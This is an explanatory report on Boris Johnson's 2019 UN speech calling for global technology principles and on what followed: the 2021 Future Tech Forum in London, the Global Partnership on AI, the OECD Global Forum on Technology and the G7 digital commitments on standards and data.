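# Boris Johnson's 2019 call for global technology norms and what followed from it

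## What did Johnson ask for at the United Nations?

On 24 September 2019, two months after becoming prime minister of the United Kingdom, Boris Johnson gave his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York and spent nearly all of it on technology. He asked governments to agree common principles for emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology, nanotechnology and internet-connected devices, and invited them to a summit in London the next year. In November 2021 the digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, welcomed delegates to the "inaugural Future Tech Forum", which its hosts described as the summit Johnson had announced. Two years later, under another prime minister, the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Any attempt to trace the Bletchley summit back to the speech has to start from what Johnson asked for, which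 was vaguer than his delivery suggested.

Hours before Johnson spoke, all 11 justices in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019) had held that his advice to the Queen to prorogue (suspend) Parliament was unlawful. The suspension covered five of the eight weeks between the summer recess and 31 October, when the UK was due to leave the European Union. Calls for his resignation followed the ruling. The Associated Press reported that he finished speaking after 10 p.m., towards the end of more than 12 hours of speeches, and was flying home within the hour. The official video record, the United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2019), runs for 16 minutes and 37 seconds.

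### The argument

Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, began by saying that people controlled tools like print, steam, aviation and atomic energy, but that in the digital age this is "not necessarily the case". His reason was that connected devices collect data on their owners. A mattress will monitor nightmares, a fridge will beep for more cheese, and each device will send its record of the household to a "great cloud of data" that the household can neither find nor control. He said the sensors that find a driver a parking space could also keep every citizen under round-the-clock surveillance.

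Johnson then turned to the ownership of data. He said people who tap on their phones all day are "becoming a resource" and called data "the crude oil of the modern economy", but said nobody knows who should own the oilfields, who has title to the money or who decides how the data is used. He also questioned whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage, insurance, surgery or medicine. "How do you plead with an algorithm?" he asked, and how would anyone know that its makers had not programmed it to cheat? His last warning, a political one, was that messaging platforms could delete offending words in real time, which he said already happens in some countries. He called this "digital authoritarianism" and named no country.

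About halfway through the speech, Johnson began to argue against fear of technology. He said this fear was as old as the myth of Prometheus and placed opponents of vaccination in the same tradition. He rejected such "anti-scientific pessimism" and listed benefits of technology, including cochlear implants, a navigation app for blind people, mobile money in African countries and genome sequencing. Because the same technology can serve either future, he argued, the outcome depends on the values of the people who design it. He said those people sat on academic committees, company boards and industry standards groups, and were "making ethical judgements" month by month while governments paid attention to other things.

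That last step is the best part of the speech, and most of what he then asked for depends on it. His accompanying appeal to history is weaker. Johnson reminded the Assembly that it had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 "with no dissenting voices". No state voted against it, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia, so the consensus he wanted to recover for technology had never been complete.

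### The requests

Johnson made five requests, leaving aside his jokes about London's weather and its Michelin stars. They all come after the eleventh minute in Rev's *Boris Johnson Speech Transcript* (2019), a timed record of the speech as he delivered it.

| Request | Johnson's wording | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Values in design | Technologies "designed from the outset for freedom, openness and pluralism" | Products, laws or purchasing rules that differ as a result |
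| Transparency | Ethical judgements in design "transparent to all" | A duty on companies to publish those judgements, or an agreed way of doing so |
| Standards bodies | "our voices heard more loudly" | More experts, committee chairs and proposals from the UK and its partners |
| Common principles | "a common set of global principles" | An agreed text with more signatories, or more content, than existing ones |
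| Summit | London, "next year", with "the broadest possible coalition" | A meeting in 2020 with guests from well beyond the UK's usual allies |

Johnson specified a place and a year only for the summit. He introduced the common principles with the words "above all", so they were probably his main request. The first request is closer to an aspiration, and it is hard to think of evidence that would show a government had failed to meet it.

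Johnson said the summit's hosts would "seek to assemble" a coalition "to take forward this vital task". He did not quite promise that the summit would adopt the principles, and a well-attended conference with no agreed text would fit his wording. Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* reported agreement on the principles as the aim, which is a natural reading.

Johnson wanted an unspecified "we" to agree the principles, and the only venue he offered was London. He did not ask the UN to do this work, although UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* reported in its headline that he had called on the UN "to set global standards". He asked the UN to ensure that no country missed out on the benefits of technology.

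The main difficulty is that Johnson did not make clear whom he meant by "we". He described the mission as belonging to the UK "and all who share our values", and minutes earlier he had condemned governments that censor their citizens' messages. Yet some of those governments had seats in the hall, and his invitation covered them too. A coalition of states committed to pluralism would be much smaller than the broadest possible one, and he did not indicate which he would choose if he could not have both.

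Johnson asked who should own data and who should decide on its use, but he also proposed no rule on ownership, access or transfer across borders. He mentioned AI by name only when he asked whether it would mean "helpful robots" caring for the old or "pink eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race, though his more relevant passage on mortgages and medicines is also about AI. He put forward no treaty, institution or draft text. Governments gained what control they have over nuclear technology through treaties and an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Johnson made a comparison with nuclear power, "capable of both good and harm", but suggested no counterpart to either. His quarter-hour speech was too short to set out a draft agreement, but he could have announced that one was coming.

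### Principles, norms and standards

Johnson wanted principles "to shape the norms and standards" for new technology. The differences between principles, norms and standards matter for judging what the UK did next, though politicians often use the words interchangeably. Facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces, illustrates these differences.

A principle is a broad, usually non-binding statement of what technology should respect, such as "AI should respect privacy and not discriminate." Almost any government can sign this, because it leaves open whether the police may scan the faces of a crowd.

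A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies behave, whether or not anyone has written it down. If most governments came to believe that a decent police force does not scan the faces of peaceful protesters, that would be a norm, and a government that broke it would face criticism and damage to its reputation. States sometimes negotiate written norms. Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week in Review*, described a UN working group meeting that December to discuss norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.

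A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product, protocol or process works. It is usually voluntary, though companies that want to sell compatible equipment have good reason to follow it. A standard for facial recognition might specify the image format, how to measure errors, or the fields in the database.

In the same bulletin, Segal reported on leaked documents in which Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the draft required systems to store the features they detect, including race and skin colour. Human rights lawyers objected that this went beyond technical specification into policy. They had a point, because once every compliant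 system has a field for race, searching a city's cameras by race becomes easy. A committee of engineers can therefore settle a question that the principle left open without any minister noticing.

Standards can also put a principle into effect. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes how the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes standards, does this in its P7000 series. For transparency, P7001 requires autonomous systems to disclose their operating logic and limits. P7003 sets out methods for finding and reducing bias in training data and results. For facial recognition, that could mean comparing error rates across skin colours before anyone buys the system.

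So Johnson had good grounds for wanting a louder voice in standards bodies, the organisations in which companies, experts and governments write these specifications. The ITU documents came to light some ten weeks after he spoke and cannot have prompted him, but the contest over standards was already under way. *Digital trade and digital technical standards* (Bergsen, Caeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes China, often informally aligned with Russia, as promoting state control of the internet and emerging technology in standards meetings as well as at the UN. The US, the EU and the UK pressed for an open internet and for a say for companies and civil society. Segal explained why the ITU mattered: Europe and North America have their own standards bodies, so companies from elsewhere tend to drive the ITU's work, and the Chinese firms hoped its standards would open markets in developing countries.

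It is less clear how a prime minister could amplify anyone's voice in standards bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as the most active and best-established group in AI standards. Both ISO and the IEC are non-governmental, and their members are national standards organisations and committees. In practice, gaining influence means sending competent people to meetings for years. World Politics Review's *The West’s Wakeup Call on Digital Tech Standards* (2021) found the speech's line about "standards bodies" incongruous and predicted that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, would laugh Johnson out of the room. The article is probably right about how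 his manner would be received, but that does not refute his claim that the standards matter.

### The principles that already existed

On 22 May 2019, four months before the speech, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness. People should be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system and to understand what it decides about them. Systems should be secure and safe throughout their working lives. The organisations and individuals that build or run them should be accountable for how they work.

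CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* counted 42 signatories, made up of the 36 OECD members of the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil. According to the OECD's current edition of the principles, recommendations of this kind are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best.

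In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted the five principles almost word for word. In its annex, the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note" of the accompanying recommendations to governments. China and Russia had therefore already endorsed "human rights and democratic values" in AI, which suggests that governments can sign up to a text of principles without committing to much.

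Britain was among the countries that adopted the OECD principles. A government news story of November 2019, *AI: Beware the Robots*, cited them as something the UK and Australia had in common. It reported on a visit to Australia by two British-based experts, who called global guidelines helpful but thought domestic law, culture and politics should govern how a society uses AI. They also dismissed fears of a robot takeover as "pure science fiction", about five weeks after the prime minister had mentioned terminators in his speech.

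In New York, Johnson praised the work of the EU, the Commonwealth and the UN but left out the OECD and the G20. The omission is odd, because the OECD text already met some of what he asked for. One provision partly answers his question "how do you plead with an algorithm?" by saying that people harmed by an AI system should get plain information about the logic behind a decision, so that they can challenge it. Under another, governments should promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI.

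A new set of principles could still have added to the existing ones in three ways. It could have covered smart cities, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which Johnson also talked about, while the OECD text covered only AI. It could have been open to all 193 UN members, well beyond the OECD and the G20. And it could have addressed surveillance and freedom of expression, the two subjects on which Johnson was most heated. The 2019 principles mentioned neither, and the OECD added freedom of expression only in its 2024 revision. But the second and third additions would have been hard to combine, because governments that censor would not have signed a text with strong provisions against censorship. A text that every member could sign would have looked much like the one the G20 already had.

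### The reception

Most of the coverage focused on Johnson asking whether synthetic biology would bring "terrifying limbless chickens to our tables". News outlets around the world repeated that phrase and his reference to terminators. The Associated Press called the speech "a caffeinated screed". Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) described laughter and baffled looks from the delegates who remained in a "largely deserted hall". Both reports noted that he had avoided the court ruling.

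The trade press was kinder. Verdict, a technology news site, called the terminator line a "lazy cliche" but judged that much of the speech did not greatly exaggerate the questions governments faced, especially about who owns data. It also pointed out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had already given citizens back some power over their data, a model that Johnson passed over. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* treated the summit as serious news but called the details "thin". ITPro asked the government for more but had received no reply by the time of publication.

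Others doubted Johnson himself. His government faced allegations at the time that it might use data from visitors to its website, Gov.uk, to target political messages. The official in charge of the site told reporters there was "nothing sinister" in the data gathering, according to Computer Weekly's report on the summit. The South African columnist Anthony Butler, in *Boris’s fake Don Quixote lances scrutiny of dark AI arts* (2019), accused Johnson of playing the clown at the UN while planning to use algorithms to bypass the democratic process at home.

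*Why do British politicians have so little to say about technology?* (Weiss, 2022) cited the speech as a sign of scepticism about technology at the centre of the British government. The passage it quoted comes entirely from the dark first half of the speech, and the quotation turns Johnson's question about whether a "cold and heartless future" awaits into a description of one. The full speech does not support Weiss's claim. A better criticism is that the speech lacked detail, and Parliament soon had trouble getting more. In a written question reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, an MP asked the digital secretary what plans she had made for the London summit and how she would consult the public. The department replied that it had "not proved possible to respond" in the time available before prorogation.

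## What happened to the London summit he promised?

On 16 October 2019 an MP asked the Cabinet Office almost the same question, and this time a minister replied. Five days later, Oliver Dowden (2019), in *Technology*, told Parliament that planning for "the London Summit in 2020 is ongoing". He repeated the speech's phrase about freedom, openness and pluralism, said the government would seek participants from academia, industry and civil society, and promised further details "in due course". The MP had also asked how the government would consult the public, but Dowden gave no plans for doing so. His answer seems to have been the government's last public statement about a summit in 2020.

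### The year without a summit

No such summit appears to have taken place in 2020, and the government does not appear to have explained why. The coronavirus pandemic is the obvious explanation, but nobody in government seems to have given it. The contrast with the UN climate conference in Glasgow is awkward. At the start of April, ministers announced that the climate talks would move to 2021, gave the outbreak as the reason and promised a new date as soon as possible (Honeycombe-Foster, 2020, *COP26 climate summit shelved for a year amid coronavirus outbreak*).

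As far as the public knew, the technology summit had only a city and a year, so ministers could let it lapse without cancelling anything. The climate conference, by contrast, had a venue, a minister in charge and an expected 30,000 delegates, so any change of plan had to be announced. Ministers may have let the technology summit lapse before the virus arrived, since five months passed between Dowden's answer and the first lockdown, apparently without any of the details he had promised. The pandemic may still be the whole explanation, but the record does not establish that.

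In June 2020, Johnson opened London Tech Week, an annual industry gathering that had moved online, but this was not the summit he had promised. UK Tech News' *UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson launches London Tech Week's virtual sessions* (2020) quotes him praising technology for keeping people in touch during lockdown and boasting of the investment going into British start-ups.

### A forum under the G7

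By April 2021, the government was again planning a London meeting on the future of technology. The UK held the rotating presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, that year. Dowden, by then digital secretary, chaired the meeting of G7 digital ministers on 28 April. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2021) welcomed a "Future Tech Forum" that the UK would host in September. The G7 leaders also welcomed it when they met in Cornwall in June. The Boston Global Forum's *From G7 Summit Cornwall 2021* (2021) reproduces their text, which added that the OECD would support the Future Tech Forum.

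The forum met at the Science Museum in London on 29 and 30 November, not in September as planned. This was eleven months after the end of the year Johnson had named. The government seems to have given no reason for this delay either. Dorries had taken over from Dowden in September, which may have contributed.

Officials gave two accounts of where the forum came from. In her opening speech, Dorries told delegates that the prime minister had "announced this summit" at the UN in 2019. The UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, for which she wrote the foreword, introduces it as "a commitment made under our G7 Presidency" and does not mention the UN speech. A statement by the UK G7 Presidency (2021) on the forum's second day likewise listed the event as support for the G7's digital work.

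Both accounts can be true. The government had not kept Johnson's promise when it began its year in the G7 chair, and it could well have used that position to do so. The April declaration's phrase about "building a broad coalition" to shape technology seems to echo Johnson's wording. But Dorries had every reason to credit Johnson, who was still prime minister and her boss. Most likely, the 2019 promise kept the idea alive and the G7 gave it its form. The evidence for this is only one sentence in a speech and the similar wording in the declaration. Without the planning papers, nobody can say whether the forum would have existed if Johnson had talked about something else in New York.

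The verdict on the summit also depends on which account of its purpose is used. It met the G7 ministers' request for like-minded democracies to discuss how technology could support open societies and help with global problems, but Johnson had set a standard that was harder to meet.

### Two days at the Science Museum

About 200 people took part, some of them online. In her chair's statement on 3 December, Dorries said that representatives of "over 20 like-minded democratic countries" had attended. At the opening she had named South Korea, Kenya, Finland, the United States and Singapore, which was then negotiating a digital trade agreement with the UK. The forum reached beyond the G7, but Johnson had invited the whole General Assembly, and little more than a tenth of its members seem to have been in London.

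The hosts intended a smaller group. The G7 declaration had described the guests as "like-minded democratic partners" seven months earlier, when Dowden was still in charge. Dorries told attendees that the UK had assembled "the broadest possible coalition", but this was true only if the possible members were limited to governments that Britain already agreed with. Johnson had not said whether he preferred a broad coalition or one with shared values, and by April 2021 his government had chosen shared values.

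Leaving out authoritarian governments was defensible. Part of the agenda was how to stop them from redesigning the internet to give themselves more control, and a frank discussion of that is hard to imagine with them in the room. But their absence meant that nothing agreed in London could have been global in the sense Johnson had used.

The first session, on technology and democracy, brought together Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Danish prime minister and NATO secretary general, the Microsoft vice president John Frank and the British digital minister Julia Lopez. Much of the later programme covered health and climate. The UK Government's report describes three sessions on health, about AI in hospitals, the use of health data, and "human augmentation" through nanotechnology, biology and materials, and two on technology for cutting carbon emissions. The augmentation session came closest to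 Johnson's worries about tiny robots and synthetic biology, but its examples were stem cell therapies and gene editing. The report mentions the ethical and legal questions about augmentation only briefly.

AI appears throughout the report, nearly always as something useful. It can spot cancer earlier, forecast demand for electricity, or charge electric cars when green power is cheapest. The main worry on record is bias. Participants argued that developers must train models on large and varied enough data for them to work for the people they are meant to serve. Dorries had gone further in her keynote, claiming that "almost all experts" expect machines to become more intelligent than humans within this century. She gave no source, and neither her statement nor the report discusses the claim. That sentence is almost the only sign of the later British interest in the dangers of the most capable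 AI systems.

The forum moved furthest from the speech in its discussion of data. In New York, Johnson had warned that people were becoming a resource for whoever held their data. In London, participants identified the public's lack of trust as a major obstacle to data sharing. They called for openness about how companies and governments collect and use data, and discussed technical safeguards, such as secure computing environments where approved researchers can analyse health records stripped of names. But they also wanted publicity campaigns to make the case for large-scale data collection, and Dorries's statement proposed to "reframe access to data as a public good". The forum did not answer Johnson's question about who should own the data.

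Participants complained that authoritarian governments were trying to bring the internet's technical workings under state control, and that a handful of companies had come to own much of its infrastructure, which gave them too much influence over its future design. They proposed defending the existing bodies, including the Internet Engineering Task Force, and training newcomers to take part in them. This is at least a practical version of Johnson's wish for a louder voice in standards bodies, though it would take years of work, mostly by people who were not ministers.

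Participants were cautious about regulation. They encouraged governments to introduce "good enough" rules quickly, even if this left companies less certain about the future. They liked voluntary codes and "regulatory sandboxes", in which a regulator lifts some rules so that firms can test a product under supervision. They also admitted that regulators had historically been weak at enforcing existing rules.

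One item in the report addresses Johnson's demand for transparency. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, was helping to pilot a standard under which public bodies would disclose the algorithms they use to support decisions. The first tier would explain in plain terms how and why a public body uses a tool, and the second would give details of the data, the risks and who is responsible. The standard answers Johnson's question, "how do you plead with an algorithm?", better than anything else in the report. But it was a domestic project already under way, it covered only the public sector, and the forum neither created it nor asked other countries to adopt it.

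### The missing principles

The forum ended without an agreed set of principles. Dorries's statement lists "core principles of innovation, trust and inclusion" alongside democratic values such as freedom, open markets and human rights. But she issued it as chair, with no list of governments endorsing it, and the words are too general to guide a decision about any technology. One more specific principle, that behaviour which is illegal offline should be illegal online, appears only as something the forum "discussed".

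The fuller report came out in June 2022. Near the end is a list of questions for governments. One concerns a framework for future technology that "upholds our shared principles", and the next sentence begins "What are those principles". The summit was supposed to settle that question, but the hosts were still asking it after two days of talks and six months of drafting.

The rest of that sentence raises the question of how the principles "set us apart from strategic adversaries". Johnson had wanted global principles, but principles that everyone shares cannot distinguish one camp from another, so the government's aim had changed by 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and Dorries's foreword cites Russian disinformation about the invasion, but the guest list shows that the change had begun well before the war.

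Participants also seem to have doubted how much international agreement they needed. According to the report, they recognised that international mechanisms or uniform domestic rules "are not always needed" in digital regulation, and that regulators could gain a good deal by comparing notes early. But they considered international consensus on principles for data essential. Both positions are defensible, since countries with different legal systems can regulate the same product differently without much harm, whereas data that crosses a border falls under two sets of rules at once. Still, a government that thought common principles were the main task, as Johnson had said, would hardly have been satisfied with that.

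In the forum's defence, its stated purpose was "to start a global discussion" on how governments could get ahead of the next generation of technology, and it never claimed to be a negotiation. Dorries opened it by promising a "new and frank conversation". Two hundred people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments cannot draft an international text in two days, and officials who want one normally negotiate most of it beforehand. Johnson had not quite promised such a text either. Participants also said that countries with plenty of data dominate the debate about its rules and that poorer countries need a proper place in it, a point that a meeting of rich countries could easily have missed.

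The forum succeeded by that measure, but the measure is a low one. The OECD and the UN's Internet Governance Forum were already hosting such discussions, and talks that begin two years after they were called for need to produce a result.

Other governments got further on part of the agenda. At its Summit for Democracy in December 2021, days after the London meeting, the United States announced that it would build an alliance for the future of the internet, which led to the Declaration for the Future of the Internet in April 2022. The UK Government's report lists the declaration among related efforts and notes that it covered more than the London talks on the internet had, including shutdowns and online safety. Like-minded countries could evidently agree on a text when one was proposed.

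### From London to the OECD

The UK government's documents differ on whether the London forum was meant to be the first of a series. Dorries had called it "inaugural", and her statement of December 2021 promised to explore "future meetings of a similar nature" so that the dialogue would last. Six months later, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's report* (2022) described the forum as "designed as a one-off event" and said the UK would continue the discussion with the OECD. The web page that carries the report still calls the forum "inaugural". The government may have changed its plan over the winter, or it may never have had a firm one.

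The handover to the OECD did happen. According to *Spain joins the United States and the United Kingdom* (2022), from Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, the US and the UK first proposed the new forum in September 2022. Spain joined them, and on 15 December, at a ministerial meeting on Gran Canaria, officials from the three countries and the OECD announced the OECD Global Forum on Technology, a permanent venue for discussing emerging technologies. Experts were to meet regularly and ministers every two years. La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, said in *Spain teams up with the US and the UK* (2022) that the new forum would build on the one the UK had organised during its G7 presidency, so British officials are not the only source for the link between the two.

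The first meeting took place in Paris on 6 June 2023. The UK Government's *UK chairs international emerging technologies development talks* announced that Britain had committed £2 million, with additional money from the US and Spain. Froissart and Kreiling (2023), in *Global Forum on Technology Summary of the inaugural event*, counted over 300 participants from more than 50 countries, including Brazil, Senegal and Turkey. That was about twice as many countries as at the London forum, which brought the OECD closer to Johnson's broad coalition, although the organisers still spoke of like-minded countries.

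Much of the discussion in Paris resembled that at the Science Museum. Speakers on the opening panel said like-minded countries needed to "formulate and coalesce around norms and moral standards", which implies that those countries had not yet done so. They also wanted high-level conversations to produce concrete commitments. A speaker in one of the smaller sessions objected that the world does not divide neatly into democratic and authoritarian ways of governing technology, and that people in different regions mean different things by "values". This was a fair objection to how the British had framed the subject since 2019, and the summary includes no reply.

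Chloe Smith (2023), in *Secretary of State opening speech at Global Forum for Technology*, spoke for the UK as technology secretary under Rishi Sunak. She called the event "unique" and thanked the OECD, the US and Spain, but mentioned neither Johnson nor the London forum. Governments seldom advertise the ideas of a predecessor who left office in trouble, so the omission proves little about where the Global Forum came from. It does suggest that by 2023 ministers saw no advantage in presenting this work as fulfilling his promise.

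Since then the Global Forum has specialised. The OECD lists its current subjects as immersive technologies (such as virtual reality), synthetic biology and quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of particles at atomic scale for computing, sensing and communication. The quantum work seems to have gone furthest. In January 2025 the OECD published *A quantum technologies policy primer*, which sets out the technology's likely uses, its risks to privacy and national security, and the choices facing governments. That April the Global Forum held an invitation-only meeting in Madrid. The OECD's *Entangled future* (2025) reports over 200 participants from 30 countries, and speakers included officials from India, the Philippines and the UK. According to the closing remarks, the work would continue by "supporting principles development". In December, Barreneche, Benallaoua and Valenzuela (2025)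 thanked the experts in the Global Forum's quantum group for their help with *An overview of national strategies and policies for quantum technologies*.

The principles followed on 28 May 2026, when the OECD's governing council adopted a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies. Kop (2026) calls it the first intergovernmental standard for developing and using these technologies responsibly, in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*. Ministers welcomed it at their annual meeting in Paris on 3 and 4 June (OECD, 2026). The Global Forum was still active and held a side event on quantum technologies at the same meeting. The UK was one of four countries that helped organise the event, according to OECD's *International co-operation for the second quantum revolution* (2026).

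The OECD Recommendation on quantum technologies is the closest thing to agreed principles that can be traced to the London forum. It came six years and eight months after the speech and covers a technology that Johnson had not mentioned. How much the Global Forum contributed is uncertain. Business at OECD's *OECD landmark recommendation on quantum technologies* credits the forum's analysis with helping to lay the groundwork, which fits the sequence of papers and meetings. But the OECD had already written principles for AI in 2019 without any such forum, and the G7 leaders had taken up quantum technologies in 2025, so the subject had other sponsors. Kop, a legal scholar with a stake in the matter, traces some of the ideas in the Recommendation to work at Stanford and Yale, including Kop's own.

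Kop's larger complaint is that the principles are sound and familiar but insufficient. In Kop's view, governments already had enough agreed language on quantum technology but lacked deadlines, shared purchasing rules and somebody responsible for carrying out the principles. The same could have been true of the principles Johnson wanted from London. If the delegates at the Science Museum had adopted a page of them, the UK would have kept its promise more fully, but the companies designing the technology might not have changed what they did.

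## What did the UK do through the Global Partnership on AI and the G7?

In June 2020, as its own summit received less attention, the UK became one of the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Others had started the project, which brought governments and outside experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. A year later, British ministers chaired the G7 and secured promises from the other members on technical standards, data and biased algorithms. All of this suited the aims of Johnson's speech, but much of it was under way before he gave it.

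### A Franco-Canadian idea

GPAI began in 2018 as a Canadian proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The French launch announcement, reprinted in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, traces the project to a joint statement by Canada and France in June 2018. France took it up when it chaired the G7 in 2019. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), every G7 member except the United States supported the panel at the August 2019 Biarritz summit. Johnson's government had therefore backed the plan a month before he spoke in New York.

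The US changed its mind and joined in 2020. Brookings reports that the Trump administration wanted to influence the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. It also disliked any association with the climate panel, so the International Panel became the Global Partnership. The Americans suggested basing the partnership on the OECD's AI principles. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 15 June, committed 14 countries and the European Union to human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". The OECD would host the secretariat in Paris. A centre in Montreal would support the expert groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a second centre, in Paris, would support those on the future of work and innovation. A fifth group, on AI and the pandemic, followed.

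GPAI could not agree principles, which was the main thing Johnson had asked for. Brookings says that the US and some large European countries insisted from the outset on leaving policy and norms to government officials with a formal mandate. GPAI's experts were to turn existing principles into practical tools, but many had expected to recommend policy, which led to frustration and few useful outputs. Money was also short, because the founders had attracted members by keeping contributions small or voluntary. The two centres left other governments with little control over the work. Brookings considers the growth in membership, from 15 to 29, the most demonstrable success. It argues for using the OECD rather than creating new AI bodies, so it has some reason to emphasise GPAI's failings. But GPAI's own secretariat later gave lower costs and less duplication as reasons for a merger.

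### The British contribution

In a March 2022 speech, *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, the technology minister Chris Philp said the UK had given £1 million to GPAI's work on data. The government's Office for AI had also seconded an official to help set up the Montreal centre. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government listed the British experts' work among its contributions and noted that Joanna Shields, chief executive of BenevolentAI, co-chaired GPAI's steering committee.

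The £1 million supported research on who should control data, a question close to one of Johnson's. Researchers consulted more than 50 organisations about using data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people who supply it, to deal with climate change. They studied three possible cases: cyclists in London, small farmers in India and communities in Peru affected by climate migration. The cyclists, for instance, could use a trust to influence spending on infrastructure. This was a more serious attempt to answer the question than anything at the London forum. The researchers produced feasibility studies and a roadmap, but Philp did not report that anyone had set up a trust.

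Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts founding membership of GPAI among Britain's contributions to governing AI. That is fair, but the UK did not join because of the speech. The plan was more than a year old when Johnson spoke, his government had already supported it, and all the other G7 members joined too, so it would have been surprising if the UK had stayed out. The speech might conceivably have made ministers more generous once the UK had joined, but Philp did not mention it and presented the work as part of the National AI Strategy, which he had launched in September 2021.

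GPAI no longer exists as a separate organisation. In 2023, its members failed to agree new terms for keeping the secretariat at the OECD. They then considered moving the secretariat elsewhere or merging with the OECD's AI programme (GPAI, 2024). They chose the merger in March 2024, and the OECD (2024) announced it that July, with 44 countries taking part.

The GPAI name survives, and the UK is still a member. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the EU as equal members. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show that they promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and pay €20,000 a year. Members now include Saudi Arabia, so the partnership extends beyond the democracies that founded it.

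Through the merged GPAI, the OECD also supports a voluntary system in which companies that develop advanced AI report how they assess and reduce its risks. This gives companies an agreed way to disclose some of the judgements that Johnson wanted to be "transparent to all". The system is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began during its G7 presidency in 2023. Japan, Italy and Canada developed the reporting system during their G7 presidencies, after Britain's had ended.

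### What the digital ministers agreed

The UK had more influence over the G7's work in 2021, when it held the chair and so proposed the agenda. The Future Tech Forum took up one paragraph of the declaration that the G7 digital ministers agreed on 28 April. Most of the text dealt with six other subjects, from telecoms supply chains to electronic trade documents. Two of them, technical standards and the movement of data, overlap with Johnson's speech.

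The ministers said that the way engineers develop and use standards has a "real world impact on citizens and societies", which is close to Johnson's argument about ethical judgements in standards groups. They also said they opposed "any government-imposed approaches that fundamentally seek to reshape" the way standards are made. They named no country, but the description fits the state-led model that China and Russia had been promoting.

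In an annex, the G7 governments set out what they would do:

- Each would designate a point of contact, so that officials could share information and coordinate.
- They would work with companies and campaigners to track proposed standards that might have wider effects on society. The facial recognition proposals at the International Telecommunication Union are an obvious example.
- They would help under-represented groups to take part, for instance by including civil society in national delegations.
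- They would support efforts to make standards take account of existing principles, including the OECD's on AI.

The governments opposed state interference in standards while planning to do more about standards themselves, and these positions are in some tension. The ministers answered that they would contribute as one participant among many, in areas where a standard could affect citizens, democratic values or prosperity. The distinction between contributing and interfering is reasonable, but it depends on seven governments restraining themselves once they start to coordinate.

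The framework is the closest match to Johnson's request for a louder voice in standards bodies, and an official who remembered the speech could well have had it in mind. However, the ministers presented the framework as building on a G7 declaration from Italy's presidency in 2017. The last item on the list also shows a change in the British position on principles. Johnson had passed over the OECD's principles and called for a new common set, but nineteen months later his digital secretary was asking engineers to apply the OECD's.

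The other relevant annex is a roadmap for "data free flow with trust", the G7 and G20 phrase for moving data across borders while protecting privacy and security. Japan had introduced the idea in 2019, some months before Johnson's speech. In the roadmap, the G7 (2021) ministers agreed to gather evidence on data localisation, meaning rules that make companies keep data inside a country, and to look for common ground between their regulators. They also agreed to identify sectors, such as transport, where sharing data would be most useful, and to support an OECD group that was already drafting principles on governments' access to personal data held by companies.

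Johnson had worried that people were losing control of their data to whoever collected it. The roadmap instead aims to let data move more easily, and most of it concerns trade and regulation. Only the work on government access has much to do with his warning about round-the-clock surveillance.

In April the ministers did adopt one new set of principles, on internet safety, which aimed to get companies to deal with harmful material online. In New York, Johnson had worried about the opposite danger, of platforms deleting what people wrote.

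### What the leaders added

Johnson hosted the G7 leaders at Carbis Bay in Cornwall from 11 to 13 June. The G7 (2021) leaders devoted six paragraphs of their communiqué to "future frontiers", from cyberspace to outer space. They promised to coordinate more closely on "global norms and standards", so that new technologies would reflect democratic values, open markets and human rights. This wording is close to Johnson's wish for principles "to shape the norms and standards", and it is the best textual evidence that the speech influenced the summit. But the leaders wrote no principles of their own, and they referred to "our shared democratic values" without suggesting that the whole UN should agree to them.

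The G7 leaders went further than their digital ministers on standards bodies. As well as endorsing the April framework, they said they would coordinate, "where appropriate" and after consulting industry, on "engagement with and appointments to" these bodies. Appointments matter because committee chairs have some control over which proposals advance, so a government that wanted more influence would start there. The promise on appointments is also the one most likely to look to Beijing like the kind of government pressure the G7 said it opposed.

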